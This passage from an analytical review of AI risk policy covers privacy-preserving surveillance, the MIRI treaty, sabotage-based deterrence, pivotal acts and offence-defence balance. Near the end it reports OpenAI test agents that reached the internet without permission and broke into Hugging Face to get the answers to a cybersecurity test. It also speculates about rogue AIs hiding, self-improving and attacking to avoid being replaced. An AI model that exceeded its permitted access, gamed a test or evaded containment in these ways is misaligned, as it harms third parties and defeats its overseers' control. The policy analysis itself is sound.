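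Some past cases support the view that prevention would not require a police state. American regulators made nuclear power so expensive that companies built very few new plants for decades. Many countries ban human cloning, and almost nobody breaks those bans. It seems easier to stop people from inventing something than to stop them from copying it, because inventors usually need money, colleagues and institutions.

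But most of these examples cover about fifty years or less, and the bans did not have to be perfect. The Soviet Union, for instance, signed the treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments can stop AI from becoming cheap enough to build at home. Belrose pointed out in 2023 that most proposals for a pause did not restrict hardware research. MIRI later proposed an agreement that does, which would resolve her numerical objection, but only if countries comply.

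The case for an unintrusive ban also weakens with time, because it depends on acting early. A government that waited ten years to impose a ban might need much of the surveillance that the ban's supporters now call unnecessary.

Belrose thought a pause had less to offer because she was optimistic that developers could align advanced AI. That optimism does not help against someone who builds unsafe AI on purpose. But her warning about tyranny does not depend on her optimism, and it applies as much to a ban aimed at deliberate builders as to one aimed at careless companies.

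### Monitoring that protects privacy

Some forms of monitoring reveal much less than others. An airport scanner shows staff which bags need a closer look, so they do not have to open every bag. Cryptography can similarly limit what a search of data reveals. Police looking for phones that were near each of several robberies would normally have to collect the number of every phone at each scene. They can instead compare encrypted lists and learn only the few numbers that appear on all of them.

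Bostrom discusses a general version of this idea called "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to approve the system's operation, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to a system that is highly effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but says that how likely this is in practice needs further study.

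When several bodies share control of surveillance, requiring more of them to approve a search prevents more abuse but also blocks more justified searches. Suppose that there are five bodies, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a justified one. If all five must agree, only one abusive request in 100,000 succeeds, but 41 per cent of justified ones fail. If three of the five are enough, about 0.9 per cent of abusive requests succeed and about 0.9 per cent of justified ones fail. These figures assume that the bodies err independently, but a dictator who took over the country would probably take over all five at once.

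Nielsen proposes going further and developing "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. He presents this partly as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if everyone who built a superintelligence meant well.

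He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. He does not suggest copying them. Most surveillance systems, he says, have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided work among bodies with different motives and have often faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try.

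The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring. Apple cannot imprison anyone, and its customers can buy a different phone, whereas a system meant to stop every deliberate builder would need the power to arrest people and could not let anyone leave. Nielsen also says that surveillance tends more naturally toward monopoly than computing does, which makes it hard to see how competition would restrain it.

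Privacy is easiest to protect when surveillance only has to answer a narrow question, such as how much computing a chip has done. No comparable measurement would show whether a person is planning to destroy humanity. To detect such a plan, a surveillance system would have to collect and interpret records of people's conversations, purchases and movements, even if no human normally saw them.

If the protections failed, a tyrant who took over the High-tech Panopticon would have a camera on every opponent, whereas taking over a register of AI chips would show them where the chips were and perhaps let them switch the chips off.

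## Stopping governments, and whether one power would have to dominate

Governments would run almost all the controls described so far, from chip registers to surveillance, so those controls do little against a government that builds a destructive AI itself. Police can raid a cult's data centre in their own country, but not one that a foreign government protects. A state can also buy or make chips by the hundred thousand, classify the records and imprison employees who talk. If other countries attack its data centres, it can hit back, and nine states could do so with nuclear weapons.

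States are in one respect easier to stop than cults, because the people who run states usually want to live. No known government has wanted humanity to die out, and a ruler who did would need help from many people who did not. A ruler is more likely to merely accept the risk, perhaps because he wants an AI version of Kahn's Doomsday Machine or has nothing left to lose. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered his officials to destroy Germany's remaining factories, bridges and power stations. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to prevent the destruction, and many officials never obeyed the order. A ruler who could give such an order to an AI would not need officials to carry it out.

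A state might also shelter someone who is building unsafe AI on purpose without sharing his goals. Threats that wouldn't deter him may still persuade the government to act, since a government that expects to lose its data centres or its capital has good reason to arrest him. But this only works if the government knows about him and can reach him. If he works in secret, telling the government about him would help more than threatening it, and if it has lost control of the territory where he works, it will need help to reach him.

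Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed treaty, would make every country responsible for any part of a project that takes place on its soil. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to run chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop it. They also suggest that countries could treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity, which might make it harder for a government to justify protecting a builder. But the United States, China and Russia do not belong to the International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes.

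### The threat of sabotage

Governments might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

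Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Russia, for instance, would not rely on an American promise to use such an AI peacefully. It would see the project as a threat to its existence, even if the Americans meant no harm.

Rivals would need to detect such a project early by watching chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists. The main danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. This might put one country far ahead within months, or produce an AI that nobody could control.

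Sabotage could start with spies or hackers corrupting a model during training. If the project continued, they might attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and missile strikes would be the last step. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

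A simple calculation shows whom the threat would restrain. Suppose that a government would gain *V* if its project succeeded and lose *C* if rivals wrecked it, both compared with never having started. If the rivals have a probability *q* of stopping the project in time, starting it is worthwhile only when

(1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*, which means *q* < *V*/(*V* + *C*).

To deter the project, rivals need at least a 50 per cent chance of stopping it if *C* equals *V*, but only a 10 per cent chance if *C* is nine times *V*.

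A builder who wants everyone dead has almost nothing to lose, so *C* is close to zero and he will try unless failure is certain. Sabotage could still destroy his project, but the threat of it would not discourage him from starting another. If saboteurs had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt and he made five, they would stop all five only 59 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on deterrence only against rational states, and would keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

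These two aims conflict because, as Barnett and Scher point out, a company's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage its work. RAND's SL3 security level, which is meant to stop terrorists but not the best state hackers, might come close to meeting both requirements, whereas SL5 would make most sabotage by hacking very difficult. But a government that can sabotage a model can probably steal it too, and could then let it leak to terrorists.

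### Whether the threat would hold

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that much of AI progress can't be seen from outside, even though chips and buildings can. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that a superintelligence was close. Arnold also worries that fear of an attack would lead each side to try to strike first.

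Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without their proposal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also notes that racing, like deterrence, raises the risk of escalation. Their reply is good against people who prefer racing, but weaker against those who prefer a treaty with inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections too, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them.

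A threat also works only if its target believes it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that each government must think that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival would attack, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that governments would be so sure of one another, since North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* adds that some important person may never have heard about the threat.

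A threat of sabotage might be too mild to deter a government, even if everyone believes it. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues objected that a government whose project is sabotaged loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. *C* in the formula would then be small even for a government that wants to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a government would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would risk harsher attacks if it continued. Both raise *C*, but nobody knows whether they raise it enough to deter the government.

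Rivals would also have to act in time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, has argued that AI systems might go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. Rivals would have to act within what Barnett and Scher call the "breakout time", the time a country needs to get from permitted work to a dangerous AI. With 100,000 H100s, at the 40 per cent use assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about three days and one of 10^27 FLOP about nine and a half months. A government could respond to the longer run, but might not notice the shorter one until it was over.

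Sabotage would probably delay a dangerous project only for a limited time. Mowshowitz is not confident that the delay would last even months, and expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do and check more of the work. Defenders would also repair the weaknesses that earlier attacks exposed, and better chips and methods would eventually make dangerous projects easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja claim less than their title suggests. They hope that MAIM would last for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify.

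### Using force under a treaty

The MIRI treaty is one such arrangement, and it also relies on force. If there were credible evidence that a country or private group was developing superintelligence, or was about to, any member could take "protective actions", including hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

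A country that used force would have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack as an excuse to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. Scher and colleagues think stating these rules openly would strengthen deterrence and make abuse harder.

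A member could strike without asking permission. The treaty's Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would review the strike afterwards. Both would have to agree before the council could criticize it, so either could block criticism of its own strike. Surprise inspections would also need the council's unanimous agreement, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still use its own spies and satellites, but if they found something suspicious and the other country refused an inspection, few options short of sabotage would remain.

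The ordinary procedure might also be slow. A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision to send them. A training run at a large data centre could pass the treaty's limit within hours. Passing the limit would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, though, and inspectors already at the data centre might notice the run sooner.

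Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for attacks of this kind. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed it to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. But Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and were much weaker than their attackers, so these cases are weak evidence of whether China would bomb an American data centre, or what would happen if it did.

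### Hold-outs and the risk of war

The agreement would need nearly every country with advanced chips to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American level of the time in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably reach that level in a couple of years. They did not estimate when anyone would build a superintelligence. Barnett and Scher still see some value in a brief American halt, because it would show that the government was serious and give diplomats time to negotiate.

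*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that few governments would refuse to join a ban if they understood the danger. North Korea built nuclear weapons illegally but has never used them, because its leaders do not want to die. Some leaders might take the risk of building a superintelligence if they thought it had a 95 per cent chance of making them rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they would have no reason to build it if they thought it would certainly kill them.

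That argument depends on persuading world leaders of something many experts dispute. It also would not sway a ruler who wants everyone dead or would prefer extinction to defeat. The supplement defends military action against governments that press ahead anyway, and even war if they escalate.

Whether such a war would be justified depends on how much danger it removed. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that attacking it might start a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. If the attack would end the danger, it would lower the expected number of deaths as long as the chance of war was below 20 per cent. If it would only reduce the danger from 10 to 8 per cent, because the government could rebuild, the chance of war would have to be below 4 per cent. Someone who thinks the project is harmless would accept no chance of war, while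 someone who also counts future generations would accept a higher one, since RAND's team thought some people would most likely survive a nuclear war.

A country could also leave the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it stop. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger guarantees, such as letting the United States and China install permanent shutdown switches in each other's data centres. These switches would make it harder to leave, but they would also let each government cripple the other's economy and give hackers a reason to look for them.

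### What governments have agreed so far

Existing agreements are much weaker than this. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

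The treaty's drafters at MIRI had recommended AI hotlines between the two governments as an early step. A working hotline could help prevent the misunderstandings that worry Arnold, because one government could ask the other about a suspicious data centre before attacking it. But the announcements set no limit on training and gave neither country a right to inspect the other's chips.

Four days after the dialogue was announced, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence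 Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Outside auditors might notice an employee at one of the six companies trying to misuse a model, but the accord does not apply to other companies or to foreign governments. Trump said on the day he signed it that he would never "stifle" AI.

### Letting the first holder stop everyone else

Without an effective agreement, the first group to build a very powerful AI might try, on its own, to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. AI researchers call this a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for it in 2022, mainly because he feared that careless developers would lose control of their AI.

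Yudkowsky reasoned that a careful developer could not protect the world just by building a safe AI or declining to build a dangerous one. Chips were already widespread and training methods kept improving, so several other groups would be able to build a destructive AI within a couple of years of the leading developer. At least one probably would. The leader would therefore have to act while it still had few competitors, using an AI powerful enough to stop them. His usual example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the type of chip used to train most AI models. He used it to show how drastic the act would have to be, not as a recommendation.

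His reasoning applies even more strongly to deliberate builders, whom no warning would stop. But an AI strong enough to disable every rival could also do enormous harm if its own developers had made a mistake. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for an international ban.

Andrew Critch, who later classified scenarios of human extinction with Tsimerman, objected in 2022 to companies that plan a pivotal act. If an AI company intends to shut down its competitors by force, they have good reason to fear it and may rush to finish first or try to shut the company down. The company's employees may also find it hard to trust colleagues who are willing to impose their will on the whole world. Critch thought one group did not have to do everything itself. A group could show governments and the public what its AI was capable of and help them regulate the technology.

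Hendrycks and colleagues think that a government could not hide a huge project to monopolize superintelligence, and that its rivals would respond with sabotage or war. On this view, trying to prevent all future danger that way could itself cause a conflict. Mowshowitz finds this too pessimistic, because countries have rarely attacked each other to prevent a speculative future threat.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of whether a dominant power would stop its rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The American government did not make that threat, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A country with a monopoly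 on a powerful weapon may therefore not be willing to do what is needed to keep it. An AI able to disable foreign projects without killing anyone might make the decision to stop rivals easier, but it might not be that precise.

### If the first strike wins

Some people who expect AI to improve gradually think nobody will manage a pivotal act. The leading project would be only a little ahead, so it would have to hack its rivals one by one and then watch for new ones. A failed attempt could lead to nuclear war. They expect powerful AI systems to spread instead, until someone orders one to hide, improve itself and attack, and whoever strikes first would then win.

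The claims that a first strike wins and that preventing others from building a dangerous AI is hard seem to contradict each other. If a first strike wins, the leader can strike first and easily stop everyone else. If prevention is hard because rivals would survive the leader's attack, a later attacker's first strike should not win either.

There is no contradiction if the two attackers want different things. A government that wants to prevent extinction has to find every dangerous project, disable it without killing large numbers of people, and keep finding new ones. Someone who wants everyone dead doesn't have to find the projects, spare anyone or run the world afterwards, but faces other difficulties, such as reaching isolated survivors. Killing everyone could therefore be possible even where careful prevention is not.

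A ruthless government would find prevention easier than a careful one would, because it could bomb data centres in crowded cities and accept the deaths. A first strike might therefore succeed only if it came from a government that should not be trusted with the power it would gain. Waiting would make this worse, because an attack would kill more people with each additional country that had a powerful AI.

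It also matters how long prevention has to last. A government that couldn't rule the world forever might still be able to delay every rival for five years, and it could use that time to negotiate a treaty. But anyone deliberately building unsafe AI whom the government had missed could use the same five years to keep working.

Other people reject both sides' assumption that attackers generally have the advantage. Attackers may have it in biology but not in, say, computer security. If so, a world with several powerful AI systems might be stable enough that nobody would need to strike first.

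### Who would hold the power

The risk of extinction rises with the number of independent holders of an AI able to kill everyone. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of using it to do so in any given year, independently of the others. Over 50 years, the probability of extinction would be about 5 per cent with one holder, 22 per cent with five and 92 per cent with fifty. This is the basic argument for a singleton, one agency that dominates the world.

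But the calculation assumes that a single holder would be as cautious as each of several competing holders. It might be more cautious because it had no rivals to fear, or more reckless because nobody could punish it. Even if it never killed anyone, it could become the permanent tyranny that Caplan and Ord describe.

Barnett and Scher compared four broad scenarios and gave each a rating for four kinds of risk:

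| Scenario | Misuse | War | Loss of control | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, then do so | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| The United States races to gain control of AI worldwide | Low | High | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | Medium | High | Medium |

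The misuse category includes most deliberate builders. American control, mutual sabotage and a halt all receive the same rating for misuse, so on this comparison American control offers no extra protection from it and is worse in other ways. The ratings are judgements by two researchers at an institute that campaigns for a halt, and they cover how dangerous each scenario would be but not how likely governments are to achieve it. Someone who thinks a halt is politically impossible could accept every rating and still prefer American control to light regulation.

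If a private company carried out a pivotal act, very few people might hold the power. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Courts and legislators could restrain those people beforehand, if they knew about the plan and acted in time. Employees could refuse to help, as Speer and other officials did in 1945, but the company would need few of them if an AI did most of the work. Once the act had succeeded, no outside army or company would be strong enough to reverse it.

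The best time to impose restraints is therefore before anyone has such an AI. Developers could train it to obey only orders approved by several independent people, or place its weights in a facility that no single government controlled. They could also limit its task to finding and disabling dangerous AI projects. These restraints would be only as reliable as the methods for aligning and securing the AI, and a group in a hurry might skip the restraints altogether.

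Several governments could also hold the power jointly. They would agree to stop others from building a superintelligence, share the benefits of the AI they already had, and use force only to uphold the ban. The MIRI treaty has a similar structure, with the United States and China in charge. Countries would remain independent in most matters, but a small country that wanted to build a superintelligence would face two superpowers with the right to bomb its data centres, which together would be much like a singleton to that country.

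Under a joint arrangement, each superpower could be stopped only by the other, at the risk of nuclear war. The arrangement would therefore give the least protection against a leader in Washington or Beijing who built unsafe AI on purpose.

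## Defending against a hostile AI instead of preventing it

Inspectors, police and rival governments could all miss one person building unsafe AI on purpose. If that person released a hostile AI, people might still survive by containing it or limiting the harm it could do. Those who expect this to work think defenders will have more chips and better AI than any attacker. Critics reply that an attacker who only wants to destroy may not need more chips or better AI than the defenders.

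### The case that defenders would win

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive even a "maximally evil" superintelligence. He thinks the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in output per person. Barak accepts that a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if it were the only one. He expects it to fail if many people have a superintelligence and most of those people mean well.

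Barak treats compute as a rough measure of intelligence. The world's compute will be divided among attackers, defenders, and businesses that take no part in the fight. Police forces, armies and other protectors currently have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and Barak thinks order will last as long as defenders also have far more compute than attackers. AI might help attackers more than defenders, but not infinitely more. He also expects the resources needed for an attack to rise faster than its death toll, which would make killing everyone extremely hard.

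Barak adds that attackers are often limited by something other than intelligence. He thinks better calculation might even have led the attackers to call off Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, because neither achieved what they wanted. This offers little reassurance about someone who wants everyone dead, since better calculation would only help that person succeed.

His argument works only if defenders have an overwhelming lead. When readers challenged him, he said he meant a lead like the one the United States has over North Korea, not the one it has over Russia. Defenders also have to use their lead, so he wants a fixed share of compute to go to safety at all times. And they have to discover each dangerous technology before attackers do, early enough to prepare.

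A lone builder would struggle to close a gap in compute that large, but the case for defence is weaker where it depends on having time to prepare. One reader objected that superintelligence might produce a century's worth of inventions in five years, and that defenders would have to cope with every deadly technology among them. If there were ten of these and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of coping with each, they would have only a 60 per cent chance of coping with all ten. Barak asked why defence should be infinitely harder than attack. The reader answered that it need only be too hard for the time available. People in 1825 could not have deflected an asteroid within a few years, though it is possible in principle.

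### Copying the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related idea called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever a hostile AI could do to gain influence over the future, people with equally capable AIs could do too. If those people started with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so the second player cannot have one.

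*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that an argument for the assumption requires zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. A threat to destroy things people value breaks this condition. Some goals are also easier to pursue than others, because training an AI is easier when success is easy to check, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around. Killing everyone is a simpler goal than protecting everyone while keeping them free.

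*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives an example with two players, A and B. Each values winning at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. A values losing to B at 2, but B values losing to A at 0. A moves first and can fight, pass or surrender. Fighting gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of destroying both. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

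B would fight, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 he expects from passing. A can therefore expect 1.8 from fighting, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. B wins even though he has the same weapon and moves later, because A is more anxious to avoid destruction.

Now suppose B wants everyone dead. A would get nothing by surrendering or passing, so even a careful defender in A's position should fight immediately and accept a 40 per cent chance of destruction.

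Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption also fails here for a simpler reason. It is about gaining influence, and a person who wants extinction has no use for influence afterwards. If such a person releases a deadly virus, the defenders gain nothing by releasing another.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies faster than destructive ones. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The protective technologies would guard against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation. He wants tools that keep people safe without anyone having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

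He offers this partly as an alternative to Bostrom's freedom tags. He argues that when attack is easy, people face either repeated catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control. Central authorities can also cause the danger themselves. Better defence would let a free society survive without such a protector.

Buterin's approach needs enough people to choose protective work over more profitable or exciting inventions. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that they would have to keep choosing it for generations. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries, but few movements last that long, and incentives can change a culture. One criticism that Buterin finds especially compelling is that defenders might have only about six years before superintelligence arrives, instead of the fifty his programme would need. He therefore also supports some legal controls and an emergency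 brake on computing.

### Why an attacker might still win

Some people expect someone to order a powerful AI to hide and attack. They think the AI could build automated factories, underground if necessary, and develop new weapons until it found a plan that would work. The attacker chooses when and how to strike and needs to succeed only once, so defenders have to prevent every attempt.

But a hidden AI would have fewer chips and factories than the rest of the world, so it would fall further behind if both kept improving. Falling behind would ruin its plans if relative power decides the outcome, as Barak believes. It would matter much less if killing everyone takes only a fixed level of ability. Much of the disagreement between the two sides of this debate is about which of these is true.

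The attacker can also accept losses that a defender cannot. The safety researcher Byrnes has focused on scenarios in which an AI that doesn't care how many people die attacks before people have secured their networks and sets off a nuclear war. Even if some people survived, there might be too few capable defenders left to stop the AI.

Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that even an AI powerful enough to stop a hostile one might not be allowed to, because its owners would be liable for anything illegal it did. For example, they could not let it break into a stranger's computers on suspicion. Governments could grant emergency powers beforehand, but they would then have to prevent owners from abusing those powers.

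Some optimists reply that every owner would have superhuman advice from their AI, including a warning that a fight would end in disaster. That warning would help a frightened government but not an owner who wanted the disaster.

Defenders might at least get some practice against weak attackers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons why a rogue AI might attack while it is still weaker than humanity. It might expect its developers to replace it within months, or be mistaken about its chances. An impatient builder could make the same mistake. Defenders would learn what to fix from failed attacks, but patient attackers would learn from them too.

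### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to block what an attacker can do with a given budget. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes several other meanings of the term, including the extent of the damage, and questions whether it is useful to say which side the balance favours. Whichever side it favours, people should try to shift it towards defence. That is reasonable advice for an engineer, but a government deciding how much to rely on prevention still needs to know whether defence will be good enough.

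*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models to show that the balance between attack and defence can change even when both sides increase their spending equally. In its model of an invasion, the defender spreads its troops along a border without knowing where the attacker will strike. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at one point and break through. If both grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the whole border, while crowding limits how many attackers can usefully fight in one place. Under a common rule of thumb, the attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender at the point of attack, so a fully defended border favours the defender.

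Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*, with neither number above *N*. The attacker can expect to be left with

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
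| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. But a large lead is not enough by itself to protect the defender. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which the defender finds 50 and the attacker finds only 5. On average, 2.5 of the attacker's 5 will still work. To reduce that to 0.1, the defender would have to find 98 of the 100.

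AI could make this possible by searching code much more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and the model counts a flaw as fixed once it is found. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked because users had not yet received the fixes.

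*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that any defensive advantage depends on organizations investing in defence. Leading technology firms do, but a hospital with old computers may not. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners who secured their equipment to avoid liability for smaller disasters would also make the largest ones harder to cause.

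Organizations can also prepare to recover quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares spending on finding flaws with spending on faster response. For the cheapest attacks it considers, the best plan puts all the extra money into response. Compared with a defender who can only get better at finding flaws, this plan cuts the expected time an attacker controls the system from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and total costs from 6.57 to 4.10. Faster repair also gives attackers less reason to try. However, recovery is impossible after an extinction, and a builder who needs control only briefly would be harder to discourage.

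Software also suits defenders because they can copy a repair to millions of machines for almost nothing, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. There are also too many possible pathogens to prepare a specific treatment for each one. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later research, but their reasoning suggests that a lead in compute would help defenders less in biology than in software, unless they used it to develop protection that worked against many diseases at once.

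Whether extra investment favours the defender against a physical attack depends on the weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it might eventually do so against drone swarms but probably not against missiles. A richer country can build more interceptors but may still be unable to stop every warhead.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 technical report that it had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do in a supposedly isolated environment. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

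Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also assessed the models' behavior. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* puts the number of hostile actions at about 17,600 over several days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
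| 5 July | A second alert reveals a serious compromise, and OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and starts containing them |
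| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the research model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI took twelve days from the agents' return to the internet to begin containment, and another nine to shut down the last version it found. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI admitted early signals could have led to a faster response.

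One detail in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) supports Barak. The company investigated with GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, which helped it expose agents running on an unreleased model. By then, though, the agents had already reached the test answers. Hugging Face could recover from the theft of some data, but its response would have come too late if the agents had needed only one success to cause a disaster.

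A deliberate attack would differ in ways that mostly make it harder to contain. OpenAI wanted to stop its agents and owned the computers they ran on. A hostile builder would ignore requests for help and might hide copies of the AI in advance. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, but a hostile builder would leave these out.

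On the other hand, few private builders could match OpenAI's models or computing power, and a company that had expected an attack might have taken the alerts in May and June more seriously. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to start using groups of cooperating agents deliberately. The incident is good evidence that such agents can get past real defences. It doesn't show whether anyone could contain an AI that was trying to kill people, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

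### Air, masks, vaccines and shelters

Physical defences can save lives even if the hostile AI is still operating. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Most buildings already filter their air, and cheap testers detect the virus in a room or in a single breath. Sixty per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected. Together these voluntary measures stop the virus within two months.

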